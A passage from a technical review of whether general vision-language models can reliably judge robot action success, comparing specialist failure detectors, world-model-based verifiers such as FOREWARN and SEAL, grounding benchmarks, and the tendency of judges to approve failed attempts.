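Size explains only part of the ranking. The purpose-built detectors have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, while Gemma has 31 billion, and the smallest general model did no better than most of the specialists. But Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher than four specialists with around twice as many parameters.

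FailBench also asks only for a yes or no, so it gives no credit to the several specialised models designed to explain a failure, propose a correction or give a graded score. Navasardyan and colleagues reply that these richer answers all depend on first knowing whether the attempt succeeded. Their reply is fair for a robot that has to decide whether to try again.

### Specialists and their base models

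A fairer test of specialised training compares each detector with the general model its developers started from. Navasardyan and colleagues ran all five pairs with the same prompts, settings and images.

| Detector | Base model | Detector's score | Base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.587 | 0.675 |
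| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five detectors scored lower than their base models, and Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made these models worse at detecting failures outside their training data. The evidence is good for three of the detectors, whose scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09. By a rough calculation, sampling error on each average is about 0.01, so drops of that size are unlikely to be chance. The other two scores fell by 0.003 or less, which shows only that training brought no overall gain.

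Those two near-ties have different explanations. FailSense's base model was already at chance, so specialised training could hardly lower its score. Guardian beat its base model on six of the 13 sources and lost on seven, and its biggest gains included those on the two sources its developers created. Without those two, Guardian scores 0.596 and its base model 0.639.

*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could produce such losses. A general model fine-tuned on a narrow set of robot recordings can lose some of its broader visual and reasoning ability, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hancock and colleagues studied this in models that control robots, so it is only a plausible explanation for what happened to the detectors. Another possibility is that the detectors learned to recognise how one team produced its failure examples.

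The result is compatible with the improvement Singhi and colleagues found, because their verifier judged actions in the same two simulators that supplied its training examples, while FailBench mostly tests detectors on robots and tasks they did not train on. Training may well help in familiar settings and have no effect or do some harm in unfamiliar ones.

### Failures that depend on contact

The general models' performance varied widely between datasets, which their average scores don't show. Gemma reached 0.95 on one set of real robot arm recordings, and Gemini reached 0.89 on a set where a robot moves items between bins. On recordings of assembly work, no model scored above 0.60, and the average for all 13 models was 0.52, barely above chance.

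In the assembly recordings, a person steers a robot arm to fit parts onto a standard test board and remove them. The judge receives images of each step from two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist. The decisive detail, such as whether a peg is fully seated, may take up only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace.

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that models are reliable when success is visible in how an object moved, and perform close to chance when it depends on physical contact. This fits the scores, but they did not measure it directly. The 14 sources don't share a way of classifying failures, so the claim rests on differences between whole datasets and on cases the researchers examined by hand. The assembly recordings are also unusual in other ways, since the parts are small and a judge may need to know what a correctly assembled board looks like.

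Nobody measured how well people do on the same footage, either. If people also score around 0.60, the cameras don't capture enough information, and a better model won't help much. Some of the sources include recordings of contact forces or sound, which might settle many of these cases, but the benchmark gives the models only images and the instruction.

### What one model wrote about its doubts

Gemma writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so Navasardyan and colleagues could look for the source of its errors. In many of the cases they read, the reasoning correctly identified the doubtful point, but Gemma still approved the attempt. After a failed attempt to stack objects, it wrote, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, the reasoning left open whether a toy was inside a drawer or just in front of it, and Gemma still answered that the robot had succeeded.

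Some of its other mistakes look like failures to check the scene. A robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. It also approved an attempt in which the bowl was upside down throughout the recording. In another attempt, grapes appeared from one camera to be between the gripper's jaws, while two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma had all three views, but its judgement matched the misleading one.

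These examples suggest that Gemma judged an attempt successful unless it found proof of failure. They are weak evidence about general models as a group, because the researchers followed no fixed procedure, read a small share of the errors and drew nearly all of their examples from one model. They acknowledge these limits, although their abstract calls the bias systematic. Gemini shows some signs of the same leniency. On the source that contains only failures, it recognised 12 of 30 attempts as failures in the main test and 17 in a later run.

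Gemma's explanations were longer on average when it was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464). This rules out the idea that it made errors because it wrote too little on the hard cases. It doesn't show that extra reasoning is useless, because hard cases would produce both longer explanations and more errors. Testing whether extra reasoning helps would require giving the same model the same cases with different amounts of reasoning.

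### Cropping and voting

Cropping an image might help when the decisive evidence fills only a small part of it. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini the instruction and four frames from each recording, and had it draw a box around the area needed to judge the attempt. They then cropped the fixed-camera images to that box and had Gemini judge the attempt as before. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797.

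The crop corrected 223 of the 2,166 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 63. This gain is too large to be chance, but a user would barely notice it. The effect varied widely by source. The score rose by almost 11 points in one simulator, where the camera takes in a wide scene and the important object is small. It fell by four points or more on two of the real-robot sources and rose by about two points on the assembly recordings.

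Whether a box helps also depends on the judge. In the simulator where Gemini gained 11 points, the same boxes gave Gemma no improvement. Blacking out everything outside the box worked nearly as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped area didn't help further. The benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than showing finer detail. That may be why cropping helped little with contact failures, where the details are hard to see.

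A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single model, at about three times the cost. On assembly it scored 0.55, which is worse than Gemini alone. Different models tend to make different mistakes, and all three were wrong on only 134 attempts, so a perfect way of choosing which model to trust would be right about 94% of the time. A majority vote can't do that, because it needs two of the three to be right on each attempt.

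Navasardyan and colleagues call failure detection an open problem even for current general models. FailBench supports preferring a strong general model to the specialised detectors that existed when they ran the test, but it doesn't show that the general model is reliable enough to use alone.

### Newer models and a stronger specialist

The top model in FailBench dates from 2025, and more capable ones have come out since. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on the narrower question of whether a single action achieved its purpose. The actions came mainly from robots that GPT-6 Astra controlled with numerical commands. Astra also gave the purpose of each command, such as closing the gripper on a block. A judge then received the overall task, that stated purpose, and images from before and after the action.

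People labelled 400 of these actions, 66% of them as failures. Astra's verdicts agreed with the labels 79.25% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2's 78.25%, GPT-6.1 Sol's 74.5% and Claude Opus 5.5's 72.5%. These are plain accuracies, so they are not comparable with the FailBench scores. A program that always answered "failed" would have scored 66%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 56.75%, and all four open models that Du and colleagues tested without further training scored below that. General models differ so much as judges that one model's result is a poor guide to how others will perform.

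Du and colleagues also report that Astra's agreement with people exceeds 90% once they count its corrections of the human labels. The annotators rechecked every action where their label differed from Astra's judgement, and often accepted Astra's. They didn't recheck the actions where the two matched, so shared mistakes still counted as correct and the revised figure could only go up.

The prompt had to state the purpose of each action. When Du and colleagues gave Astra only the overall task and the images, its accuracy dropped to 25.25%, and it labelled most actions impossible to verify. The same downward arm movement might succeed completely as an approach but fail as a grasp. A developer who prompts a general model with only the overall task may therefore get poor verdicts, and adding one sentence about the action's purpose could make them much better.

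The same study contains the best evidence against the case for general models. Du and colleagues fine-tuned one of the open models, Muse-Glimmer-30B, on 12,844 actions that Astra had labelled. Its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 76.25%, above Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and within three points of Astra. Judging the 400 test actions cost $0.79 with the trained model and $26.06 with Astra. Specialised training can produce a competitive judge, at least if the base model is fairly large and has a strong general model to learn from.

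This success is consistent with the losses in FailBench, because the test actions came from the same family of benchmarks as the training data, though from different episodes. Du and colleagues did not test the trained model on outside data. Its performance also depends on the general model that supplied its labels. For a developer who has one kind of robot and needs many verdicts, the result is still a good reason to train a model.

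Training models for robot work in general, rather than for judging, has shown little benefit so far. In *SCOPER*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models as agents on 870 simulated household tasks, in which the agents had to work out from images whether each action had succeeded. The best of the four models with robot training completed 8.2% of the tasks, while two general models of similar size completed 7.9% and 8.5%. Astra, the strongest general model, completed 42.1%. When the agents were told whether their last action had worked, Astra's success rate rose by 6.8 percentage points and the others' by 8.7 to 12.4. This suggests that even Astra misjudged outcomes often enough to fail some tasks.

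### Untrained verifiers in robot systems

Developers already build robots that rely on untrained judges. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers of all kinds, whose uses include choosing between candidate actions, selecting training data, supplying rewards and comparing policies. Wan and colleagues find that developers tend to learn least about the task from the approval of verifiers that take the least time and resources to consult. An untrained general model fits this pattern because it can judge almost any task from a prompt, but with no assurance that it judges well.

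In the robot arm system that Hancock and colleagues built, a fine-tuned model breaks an instruction into steps and produces the motions for each one. After every short sequence of motions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used without further training, compares images from before and after and decides whether the robot should repeat the step or go on to the next. The prompt includes the next step, and Gemini must judge whether the robot is positioned precisely enough for that step to work. It therefore has to predict whether the next action will succeed as well as assess the last one. For example, if the gripper has moved close to a carrot but would miss it on closing, the step counts as a failure.

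Hancock and colleagues also made labelled examples of completed and uncompleted steps and included them in their own model's training data. In principle, that model could have checked its own work, but they found it couldn't do so reliably and used Gemini instead. This side experiment with one model is far weaker evidence than FailBench, but it does show a team with suitable training data choosing a general model because it worked better.

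Other designs rely less on the general model's judgment. In *MotorMind*, readings from the robot can settle a question before the verifier gives a verdict, for example when the gripper's measurements show that it has lost its grip. Wei and colleagues let their untrained verifier answer "success", "failure" or "uncertain", and count a step as done only after a "success". Their agent recovered from failures more often with this verifier than without it. Both designs address a weakness that Gemma showed in FailBench, where its responses raised doubts about an attempt but still approved it.

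### Judging before execution

Much less evidence exists on whether general models can judge actions before a robot carries them out. The most encouraging result is still from Hariharan and colleagues, whose untrained, text-only judges found most of the mistakes in written records of household tasks, which averaged about 14 actions each.

The purpose was to clean up these records for training other models. The judge is prompted to describe each action in turn and assess whether the goal requires it. A second model then revises the sequence, and the judge checks it again, for up to five rounds. The first round was enough in 62% of cases, and 96.5% were finished within three rounds.

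Repeated checking helped some judges much more than others. Gemini 2.5 went from finding 74% of mistakes to 89%, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 90% to 99%. When paired with one of the revising models, o4-mini went from finding 80% of mistakes to 90%, but its share of correct flags fell from 93% to 80%. For every 100 mistakes, it caught ten more and raised about 16 more false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 did not improve. The paper's abstract reports "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", but no single judge achieved both.

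The errors show what a text-only judge can miss. In one sequence, a person setting a table picks up a plate, puts it on the table, picks up a plate and puts it on the table. The judge marked the third action as a mistake, apparently reading it as removing the first plate. An image would have made it obvious that this was a second plate. The judges also failed to notice when a person picked up an object long before it was needed. Hariharan and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges struggle to connect distant steps.

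This study supports the view that general models know how household tasks should go, but it can't show that they judge proposed actions better than specialised models, because it compared them only with hand-written rules. The judges also never had to match a word in the instruction to an object in a picture.

The closest evidence on models from late 2026 comes from *MotorMind*, which introduces 240 questions about robot manipulation, divided equally among three skills. GPT-6 Astra was right 82.5% of the time about whether a step was complete and 76.25% about whether the robot had made progress, but it picked the right type of next action only 60% of the time. The other five models also did worst at picking the next action, and the two robot-trained models that also appear in FailBench scored 20% or less on it.

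The pattern suggests that good scores on finished attempts overstate how well a model will do before execution, but the three figures don't measure difficulty on a common scale. The action questions have a different set of possible answers from the other two kinds, so guessing would give a different score on them. Picking an action is also harder in one respect than judging another model's proposal, because a judge only has to recognise a good action.

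No published study appears to have compared a late-2026 frontier model with a trained verifier at judging proposed household steps using images. Hsieh and colleagues had Astra choose between pairs of candidate motions, but that choice depends mostly on geometry, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can judge that a robot should look for a racket before trying to pick it up. Some recent work on checking before execution still uses much older general models. In *Verify2Act* (2026), GPT-4o proposes plans for a robot arm, and the checking relies on a world model, which predicts what would happen if the robot carried out the plan. When the robot executed GPT-4o's first proposal without this checking, it completed 53.3% of the tasks.

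The missing comparison would be simple to set up but expensive to run. VeGAS already provides the candidate actions, the household tasks and a trained verifier, so researchers would only have to replace its untrained verifier with a stronger general model. Du and colleagues paid about 6.5 cents for each of Astra's verdicts. At that price, the 80 verdicts VeGAS collects per step would cost about $5, and an episode of 32 steps about $167. Asking for one verdict per candidate instead of five would cut the episode's cost to about $33.

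## Whether the errors come from seeing the scene or foreseeing the action

Suppose a general model approves "put the bowl on the table" when the robot's gripper is empty. The model may have failed to detect that the gripper was empty. This is a failure of grounding, the ability to link words such as "the bowl" to the right object and its state in the image. Or it may have detected the empty gripper but failed to predict that the action would change nothing, which is a failure of causal reasoning, used here to mean predicting what an action will do.

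The two kinds of error need different fixes. Better camera angles or training on pictures of the robot's workspace can help a judge that misreads scenes. A judge that can't predict what an action will do needs a simulator or another model to predict it.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by giving the model information it would otherwise have to work out. If it sees real images of an outcome and still describes it wrongly, poor foresight can't be the cause. Misperceiving the scene is likewise ruled out if the model approves a pointless action after receiving an accurate description of the scene.

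### Household skills tested one at a time

In *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026) split household tasks into separate skills and tested ten models on each without further training. They drew the test cases from LangR and from ALFRED, the dataset behind EB-ALFRED. They also trained InternVL3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on all of the skills. Some tests measure less than their names suggest, so the table describes each one. It gives the ALFRED scores as percentages.

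| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trained 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object grounding | Name the objects visible in an image | 51 | 64 | 76 |
| Object detection | Draw a box around the object it needs (score is the overlap with the right box) | 24 | 61 | 82 |
| Main goal recognition | Say from the record of an episode whether the task is complete | 92 | 86 | 99 |
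| Subgoal recognition | Say from recent actions and images whether one part of the task is complete | 74 | 80 | 99 |
| Action prediction | Say from the current image whether a given action will succeed | 81 | 85 | 97 |
| Action grounding | Name the action that took place between two images, with its object and box | 29 | 31 | 89 |
| Step-by-step planning | Give the next action and its object | 72 | 86 | 98 |

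GPT-5 scored 92% on main goals when judging after execution. The model only has to decide whether the robot has reached the goal, not work out what the goal is. The record that Bang and colleagues define for this purpose also includes whether each earlier action succeeded, so it already contains much of the outcome.

Action grounding also tests models on actions that have already happened. The model sees images from before and after an action and must say what happened in between, so GPT-5's score of 29% is not direct evidence that it can't predict what actions do. The results are odd even as a measure of sight. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an older open model, scored only 22% on naming objects but 45% on action grounding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63% on action grounding, although the boxes it drew in the detection test overlapped the right ones by less than 2%. Differences in how models write their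 answers, such as the coordinates they use for boxes, may account for some of this.

Object grounding scores are better evidence that the models perceive the scene poorly, and they were even lower on LangR, at 35% for GPT-5 and 46% for Gemini. But the measure is strict, because it depends on how many objects the model lists and whether they are the right ones. A model's score drops if it misses a fork in the background, even though the fork doesn't matter when judging the action "open the fridge".

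Action prediction is the only test in the table that requires foresight about a given action. The model receives the image, the action, the object and a box showing where the object is, so it doesn't have to find the object itself. GPT-5 was right 81% of the time, Gemini 85% and OpenAI's o3 87%. "Success" means that the action works in the simulator, not that it helps with the task, so the test covers only part of a verifier's job.

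The models did worse on LangR, where GPT-5 got 63%, o3 73% and Gemini 82%. These are plain accuracies, and some models scored well below the 50% expected from a coin flip, including Claude at 38% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 36%. If these models gave the same answer almost every time, a program that always gave the opposite answer would have scored above 60%, about the same as GPT-5.

The five commercial models ranked in almost the same order on object grounding and action prediction in ALFRED, with Claude last on both. This could be because models need to see a scene well to predict what will work in it, or because some models are better at everything.

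Better evidence comes from a copy of InternVL3-8B that Bang and colleagues trained only to act, by teaching it to choose actions, locate objects and recognise completed subgoals. It then named 78% of objects correctly and chose the right next action 98.5% of the time, but it correctly judged whether an action would succeed in only 63% of cases, compared with 69% for the untrained copy. This suggests that a model can identify objects and choose actions well without being able to judge reliably whether an action will work. The result isn't decisive, because the narrow training may also have damaged the model's ability to answer yes-or-no questions.

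Training in foresight also seems to help the agent act. When the researchers left out training on predicting and recognising the effects of actions, the agent's success rate on ALFRED tasks fell by 9.3 percentage points, the largest drop for any skill they removed.

### Pointing at the right place

Naming the objects in a picture is a coarse form of grounding, and a robot also has to know where they are. The benchmark *Point-It-Out* (2025) tests this with about 500 questions on kitchens, other rooms, driving and robot arms, which models answer by marking the relevant part of a real image. Some questions name the target, such as the handle of the left cup. Others give only a task, such as "open the top drawer", and the model has to work out which part the robot should touch.

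Most models could handle a request like "I'm hungry, help me", where choosing a visible item of food takes little precision. They did much worse with parts of objects, places to grip and points of contact. Even the strongest models scored below 0.5 (1 is a perfect match) on parts, and the best score on how to handle an object was below 0.4. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse overall than several smaller models whose training had included pointing.

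General models have improved much since then. *RoboPIN* (2026) reports scores of 21.6 for GPT-5 and 36.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RefSpatial, a benchmark where models point to objects and free spaces. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports more than 75 for GPT-6 Astra on each of the benchmark's three parts, higher than a model trained specially for grounding. Different teams ran these tests, so the exact gap is uncertain, but different prompts are unlikely to explain 40 points or more. Astra still scored lower than the specialised model, 65.7 to 73.8, on another test that involves locating places by their surroundings. The weak grounding of 2025 models is therefore a poor guide to how well current models find objects, though current models may still be weak at the finer task of judging where a gripper should make contact.

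Some errors that look like poor vision happen because the object isn't in the image. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), general models steer a simulated body through a room to find and use objects. They usually noticed the target once it was in view, but in about half of the episodes it never was. A better image encoder would do little to help an agent or a judge when the image doesn't show the target. The models also stopped too far from objects and tried to sit down where there was no chair.

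### Predicting the effect of a named step

If the robot can carry out a high-level action, the effect is fairly predictable. After "open the fridge", for example, the fridge is open. So the judge mostly has to know whether the conditions for the step are met, such as whether the robot is at the fridge and has a free hand.

Newer models still do poorly on questions of this kind when the wrong answers are plausible. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about everyday and industrial activities, based mainly on first-person video. Of these, 300 concern the preconditions of actions and 300 their effects. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 46% of the precondition questions and 40% of the effect questions. All 15 models compared did worse on effects, although those questions may simply be harder.

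These questions are much easier to answer with annotations of the full video. GPT-5.6 Sol used such annotations to generate the questions and answers, which other models and two experts then checked. When the same model was later tested on the questions, it got 40% on preconditions and 36% on effects. Lu and colleagues kept only the most challenging cases, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a model would misjudge an ordinary household step. They also found that answers depended heavily on the images, so a wrong answer could come from misreading the video as easily as from poor foresight.

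Predictions get worse when the outcome depends on shape and distance. *CausalSpatial* (2026) shows models a still image and asks what would happen if an object moved, such as whether a car would hit a vase or an apple would fit in a bowl. People got 84% right and GPT-5 got 54%, where guessing would give about 29%. The failures involved both seeing the scene and foreseeing the action. Models began with a reasonable description, but as they reasoned at length in words, their account drifted from the positions visible in the image. Larger models answered "not sure" less often but were only slightly more accurate.

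For high-level actions, the evidence doesn't support poor foresight as the main cause of bad verdicts. In ALFRED, once the best untrained models of 2025 knew where the object was, their predictions of whether a step would work were right at least 80% of the time. They were much less reliable at listing what was in the scene. Weak grounding is therefore the more likely cause when a verdict depends on the image. But verdicts on the household benchmarks used so far often don't depend on it, since the trained verifier that Singhi and colleagues tested did almost as well without images.

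Some wrong verdicts on household steps come neither from misperceiving the scene nor from failing to predict what the action will do. A judge that takes "flipping tool" to mean a knife has misinterpreted the instruction, and one that approves picking up an unseen racket may lack the simulator's rules. Adding a missing rule to the prompt can correct the second kind of error, but sharper images or a world model wouldn't help with either.

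### Why motion commands are different

Unlike the phrase "open the fridge", a list of motion commands does not describe its result. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the robot arm's policy plans 64 commands at a time, so a single candidate plan contains more than 400 numbers.

Language models have seen very little data of this kind in training. The numbers also can't be interpreted without the geometry of the scene, because they give positions relative to the robot, while the image consists of pixels. A judge therefore has to work out where in the picture the gripper will end up. A small difference in the numbers can decide whether the robot grips a mug by the handle or knocks it over.

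Wu and colleagues set out the problem as choosing, from K candidate plans, the one with the best expected outcome:

a* = the plan a that maximises E[R(o; ℓ)], where o ~ P(o | current observation, a).

Here o is the sequence of observations that would follow from plan a, and P gives the probability of each sequence. R scores how well the outcome fits the instruction ℓ. Estimating P requires predicting what will follow from a plan, while R only requires judging a known outcome. A language model given the raw numbers and asked to name the best plan must do both at once.

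FOREWARN gives the two jobs to different models. At each decision, it samples 100 plans from the policy and groups them to get six typical ones. A world model then predicts the result of each. It compresses the current camera images into a short list of numbers called a latent state. It predicts the next state from that state and the plan's first command, then continues this way through all 64 commands.

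The researchers trained a separate world model for each task on about 300 recorded runs, which included both successes and failures.

A language model then describes the predictions in words. The team took Llama 3.2, an open model with 11 billion parameters, and replaced its image input with the world model's predicted states. They fine-tuned it on descriptions they wrote by hand, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". The same language model then uses the six descriptions and the instruction to pick a plan. FOREWARN therefore judges plans before the robot moves, but its language model works from a predicted outcome.

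### What separates the good descriptions from the bad

To find out where judges go wrong, Wu and colleagues compared several ways of describing what a candidate motion would do. A person checked each description against what happened. The figures are averages for two tasks, picking up a cup and picking up a bag of chips.

| Model that writes the description | What it receives | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
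| Fine-tuned Llama (FOREWARN) | Predicted latent states | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Latent states from the real outcome | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned Llama without a world model | Current image and motion commands | 0.37 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | Real images of the outcome | 0.52 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | Images generated from the prediction | 0.35 |

Removing the world model lowered the share of correct descriptions from 0.82 to 0.37. Both Llama models learned from the same hand-written descriptions, so this comparison isolates the effect of foresight. The cup runs ended in a grip on the handle, a grip on the rim, or a failed grasp, so guessing would give about 0.33 if these results were equally common. Even after fine-tuning, a language model that saw only the commands and the current image was hardly better than guessing.

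The comparison is a little unfair to the model without a world model, which had to learn how the arm affects objects from the descriptions alone, while the world model was trained on every frame of the recorded runs. Some training settings also differed. The result shows that a few hundred descriptions are too few to teach this kind of foresight, but not whether a language model could learn it from far more data.

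Replacing the predicted states with states from the real outcome raised the score from 0.82 to 0.85, so prediction errors lowered it by only 0.03. Wu and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of their system's remaining failures to the world model's imprecise predictions, which is hard to reconcile with such a small gain.

GPT-4o's 0.52 is the most important figure for deciding whether the errors come from seeing the scene. The model had real images of the outcome, so it didn't have to foresee anything, but it still described about half of the runs wrongly. In one case, it said the gripper was on the edge of the bag when it was squeezing the middle. Navasardyan and colleagues found the same weakness in judging contact in finished attempts.

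However, better visual perception can't account for all of the trained model's 0.85 on real outcomes. The model had learned which distinctions the descriptions make, and its latent states carried information about the robot's movements that GPT-4o was not given. Image resolution is unlikely to explain the gap, since the world model used images of only 64 by 64 pixels.

GPT-4o's score dropped from 0.52 to 0.35 when it received generated images instead of real ones. The fine-tuned Llama lost only three points when it used the same world model's predictions. The predictions must have contained most of the necessary information, but GPT-4o couldn't extract it from the generated images. Adding a world model to an untrained judge may therefore bring little benefit if the judge can't extract the information from the world model's output.

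None of these tests gave an untrained model only the current image and the motion commands, the condition closest to zero-shot judging before execution. A fine-tuned model did so poorly with this input that an untrained model of the same period would probably have done no better.

### Choosing motions for the robot

Wu and colleagues then had the robot carry out the plan each method chose. They added a third task, moving a fork into a bowl, and later changed the instructions so that a different grip was correct. For the cup, the original instruction was to serve water to a guest, which favours gripping the handle. The new one included a warning that the handle was covered in oil. The table gives success rates in per cent.

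| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new instruction | Bag, new instruction | Fork, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| FOREWARN | 80 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Classifier on predicted states | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Llama choosing directly from predicted states | 80 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Llama without a world model | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

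With the original instructions, a small classifier trained to label the world model's predicted outcomes as successes or failures matched FOREWARN on all three tasks. The classifier wrote no descriptions, so putting the predictions into language did not improve performance in this comparison.

The classifier did far worse on the new instructions because it never receives them, so it kept choosing the handle after the handle had become the wrong place to grip. This failure comes from building one idea of success into the judge and is not evidence of poor foresight. The version of Llama that chose directly from predicted states is a fairer comparison because it did read the instruction. Its average still fell from 57% to 33%, which suggests that putting the outcome into words helped FOREWARN adapt.

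The samples are small. The paper reports 20 trials per result, but every rate is a multiple of 10% and the published margins of error match ten trials. With ten trials, one run changes a rate by ten points, so the difference between 70% and 60% on the fork task is too small to be meaningful. The main improvements are large enough to hold up despite this. Across the three tasks combined, FOREWARN raised the success rate from 20% to 73% with the original instructions and from 40% to 70% with the new ones.

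A further test measured the stages of the system separately by having it judge single plans as good or bad. The step from a description to a verdict was right 93% of the time with the original instructions and 88% with the new ones. Without a world model, this step was right 95% of the time with either set of instructions, but only 35% of the descriptions were accurate, so the final verdicts were right 63% and 58% of the time, respectively. An 11-billion-parameter model from 2024 could recognize that an oily handle is a bad place to grip, but it lacked a reliable account of where the gripper would go.

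*ForeSay* (2026) replaces the language model's judgment with a score for how closely a world model's predictions match a sentence describing the desired result. On a task where a robot had to put an object in a basket without disturbing its surroundings, this method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 76% when the predictions were matched to images from a demonstration. The desired result was always the same kind of placement, so the method didn't need to adapt to new instructions, as FOREWARN does.

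### Letting a simulator do the predicting

SEAL, a later system, tests what an untrained judge can do when it doesn't have to foresee anything. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a policy that writes a short plan, such as "pick up the soup", and then produces the motions. The plans were usually right, but the motions didn't always follow them. For example, the arm might grab the cream cheese instead of the soup.

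For each written plan, SEAL samples up to ten motion sequences and runs each one in its own copy of the simulator. GPT-4o receives the plan, an image of the starting scene and two images of the simulated result, and judges whether the result fulfils the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes this check. Because the images show how each sequence would end, GPT-4o can judge it as if the robot had already executed it, without having to predict the outcome.

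These are the success rates for the policy with the most training data, in per cent:

| Test | Policy alone | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89 | 97 |
| Instruction reworded | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 81 | 91 |
| Other objects added or swapped | 91 | 98 |
| New camera angle and background | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of learned skills | 38 | 53 |

Each row is based on at least 500 trials, so the gains are far more certain than those in the FOREWARN experiments. They must also come largely from GPT-4o's judgments, since picking at random among samples from the same policy would barely change the success rate. SEAL gave no gain on new combinations of skills when the policy was trained on the smallest dataset (16% success, against 18% for the policy alone), probably because that policy rarely produced a good motion.

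GPT-4o failed to describe half of the grasps in the FOREWARN tests but was a useful judge in SEAL, probably because SEAL's questions were easier to settle from an image. Judging whether the soup is in the basket requires knowing which object moved and where it went, while describing a grasp in FOREWARN required identifying which part of a cup the fingers were touching. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o still made mistakes in SEAL when judging contact between the gripper and an object, or when one object hid another.

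SEAL's foresight was perfect by design, because the experiments ran in a simulator and the system continued from the exact state GPT-4o had approved. A physical robot would need a world model or a detailed virtual copy of its surroundings. GPT-4o read generated images poorly in the FOREWARN tests, which suggests that some of the benefit would be lost. Speed is another obstacle, because each GPT-4o verdict took seven to ten seconds.

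### Physical reasoning in newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may understand physical events better. *TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 410 questions about 200 videos. A typical question asks for the kinetic energy of a moving hand. The model, which can search the web and run calculations, has to estimate the wrist's speed from the video, look up the mass of a hand and combine the two.

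Gemini had the highest accuracy, at 50%, and GPT-5.5 got 44%. Sun and colleagues also had another language model grade the parts of each solution separately. On questions based on measurements from the video, GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 for choosing the right physical relation but only 0.42 for identifying the quantities that belong in it. Gemini scored 0.90 and 0.49. A grading model from a different company ranked the six models in the same order, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on which grader was used.

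Newer models therefore know the relevant physics but often apply it to the wrong quantities. Part of the problem is deciding which facts matter and where to get them. On the benchmark's other questions, which state the visual observations in the text, the models still scored only 0.54 and 0.59 for identifying quantities. Gemini's combined score for answers and solutions also fell from 0.71 on the easiest questions to 0.40 on the hardest, which leave more of the necessary facts for the model to find.

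These results bear indirectly on judging robot actions, because a verifier rarely has to calculate an energy and none of the questions is about what a proposed robot action would do. They are still evidence against the idea that general models misjudge physical events because they lack knowledge of the laws of physics.

For low-level actions, the evidence suggests that the first obstacle is predicting what the action will do. Language models get almost nothing from a list of motion commands, and both FOREWARN and SEAL chose well only after something else had predicted the result. Untrained models also have trouble seeing some details of a predicted result. GPT-4o could check where an object had ended up, but could not reliably tell how the gripper was holding it. No published experiment seems to have repeated these tests with a model as good at pointing as GPT-6 Astra, which might be better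 at seeing contact. Until one does, a developer who wants an untrained model to judge motions should give it a simulated outcome and ask where the objects are, and use a trained model or the robot's own sensors to check the grip.

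## Whether the models lean towards approval

A model can interpret a scene fairly well and still approve too many attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues saw this in Gemma, whose output often included a doubt about an attempt and then resolved it in the robot's favour. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to approve flawed behaviour "agreement bias" in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They posted their study in July 2025 and later extended it to newer models such as GPT-5.

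Andrade and colleagues drew most of their evidence from software agents rather than embodied ones, using about 1,300 recorded attempts to browse websites (in the VisualWebArena benchmark) or operate desktop programs (in the OSWorld benchmark). The rest came from a single simulated robot task. They tested more than 13 families of models as judges and tried 28 versions of the rating scale.

In the main tests, the models judged attempts after the agent had carried them out. Each model received the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning, and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" counted as approval. The correct answers came from scripts that check the state of the website or computer. Andrade and colleagues first repaired faults in the web scripts, and the repaired versions matched human labels on 98% of a separate set of attempts.

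### Approving failed attempts

These are the results for a weak, a middling and a strong model, in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Verifier | True positive rate | True negative rate | Discrimination | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 | 40 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 1.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 78 | 1.85 | 0.15 |

GPT-4.1 Mini approved 60% of the failed attempts. The paper's summary gives failure detection rates "as low as 50%", but its results show a rate of 34% for the smallest Gemini model.

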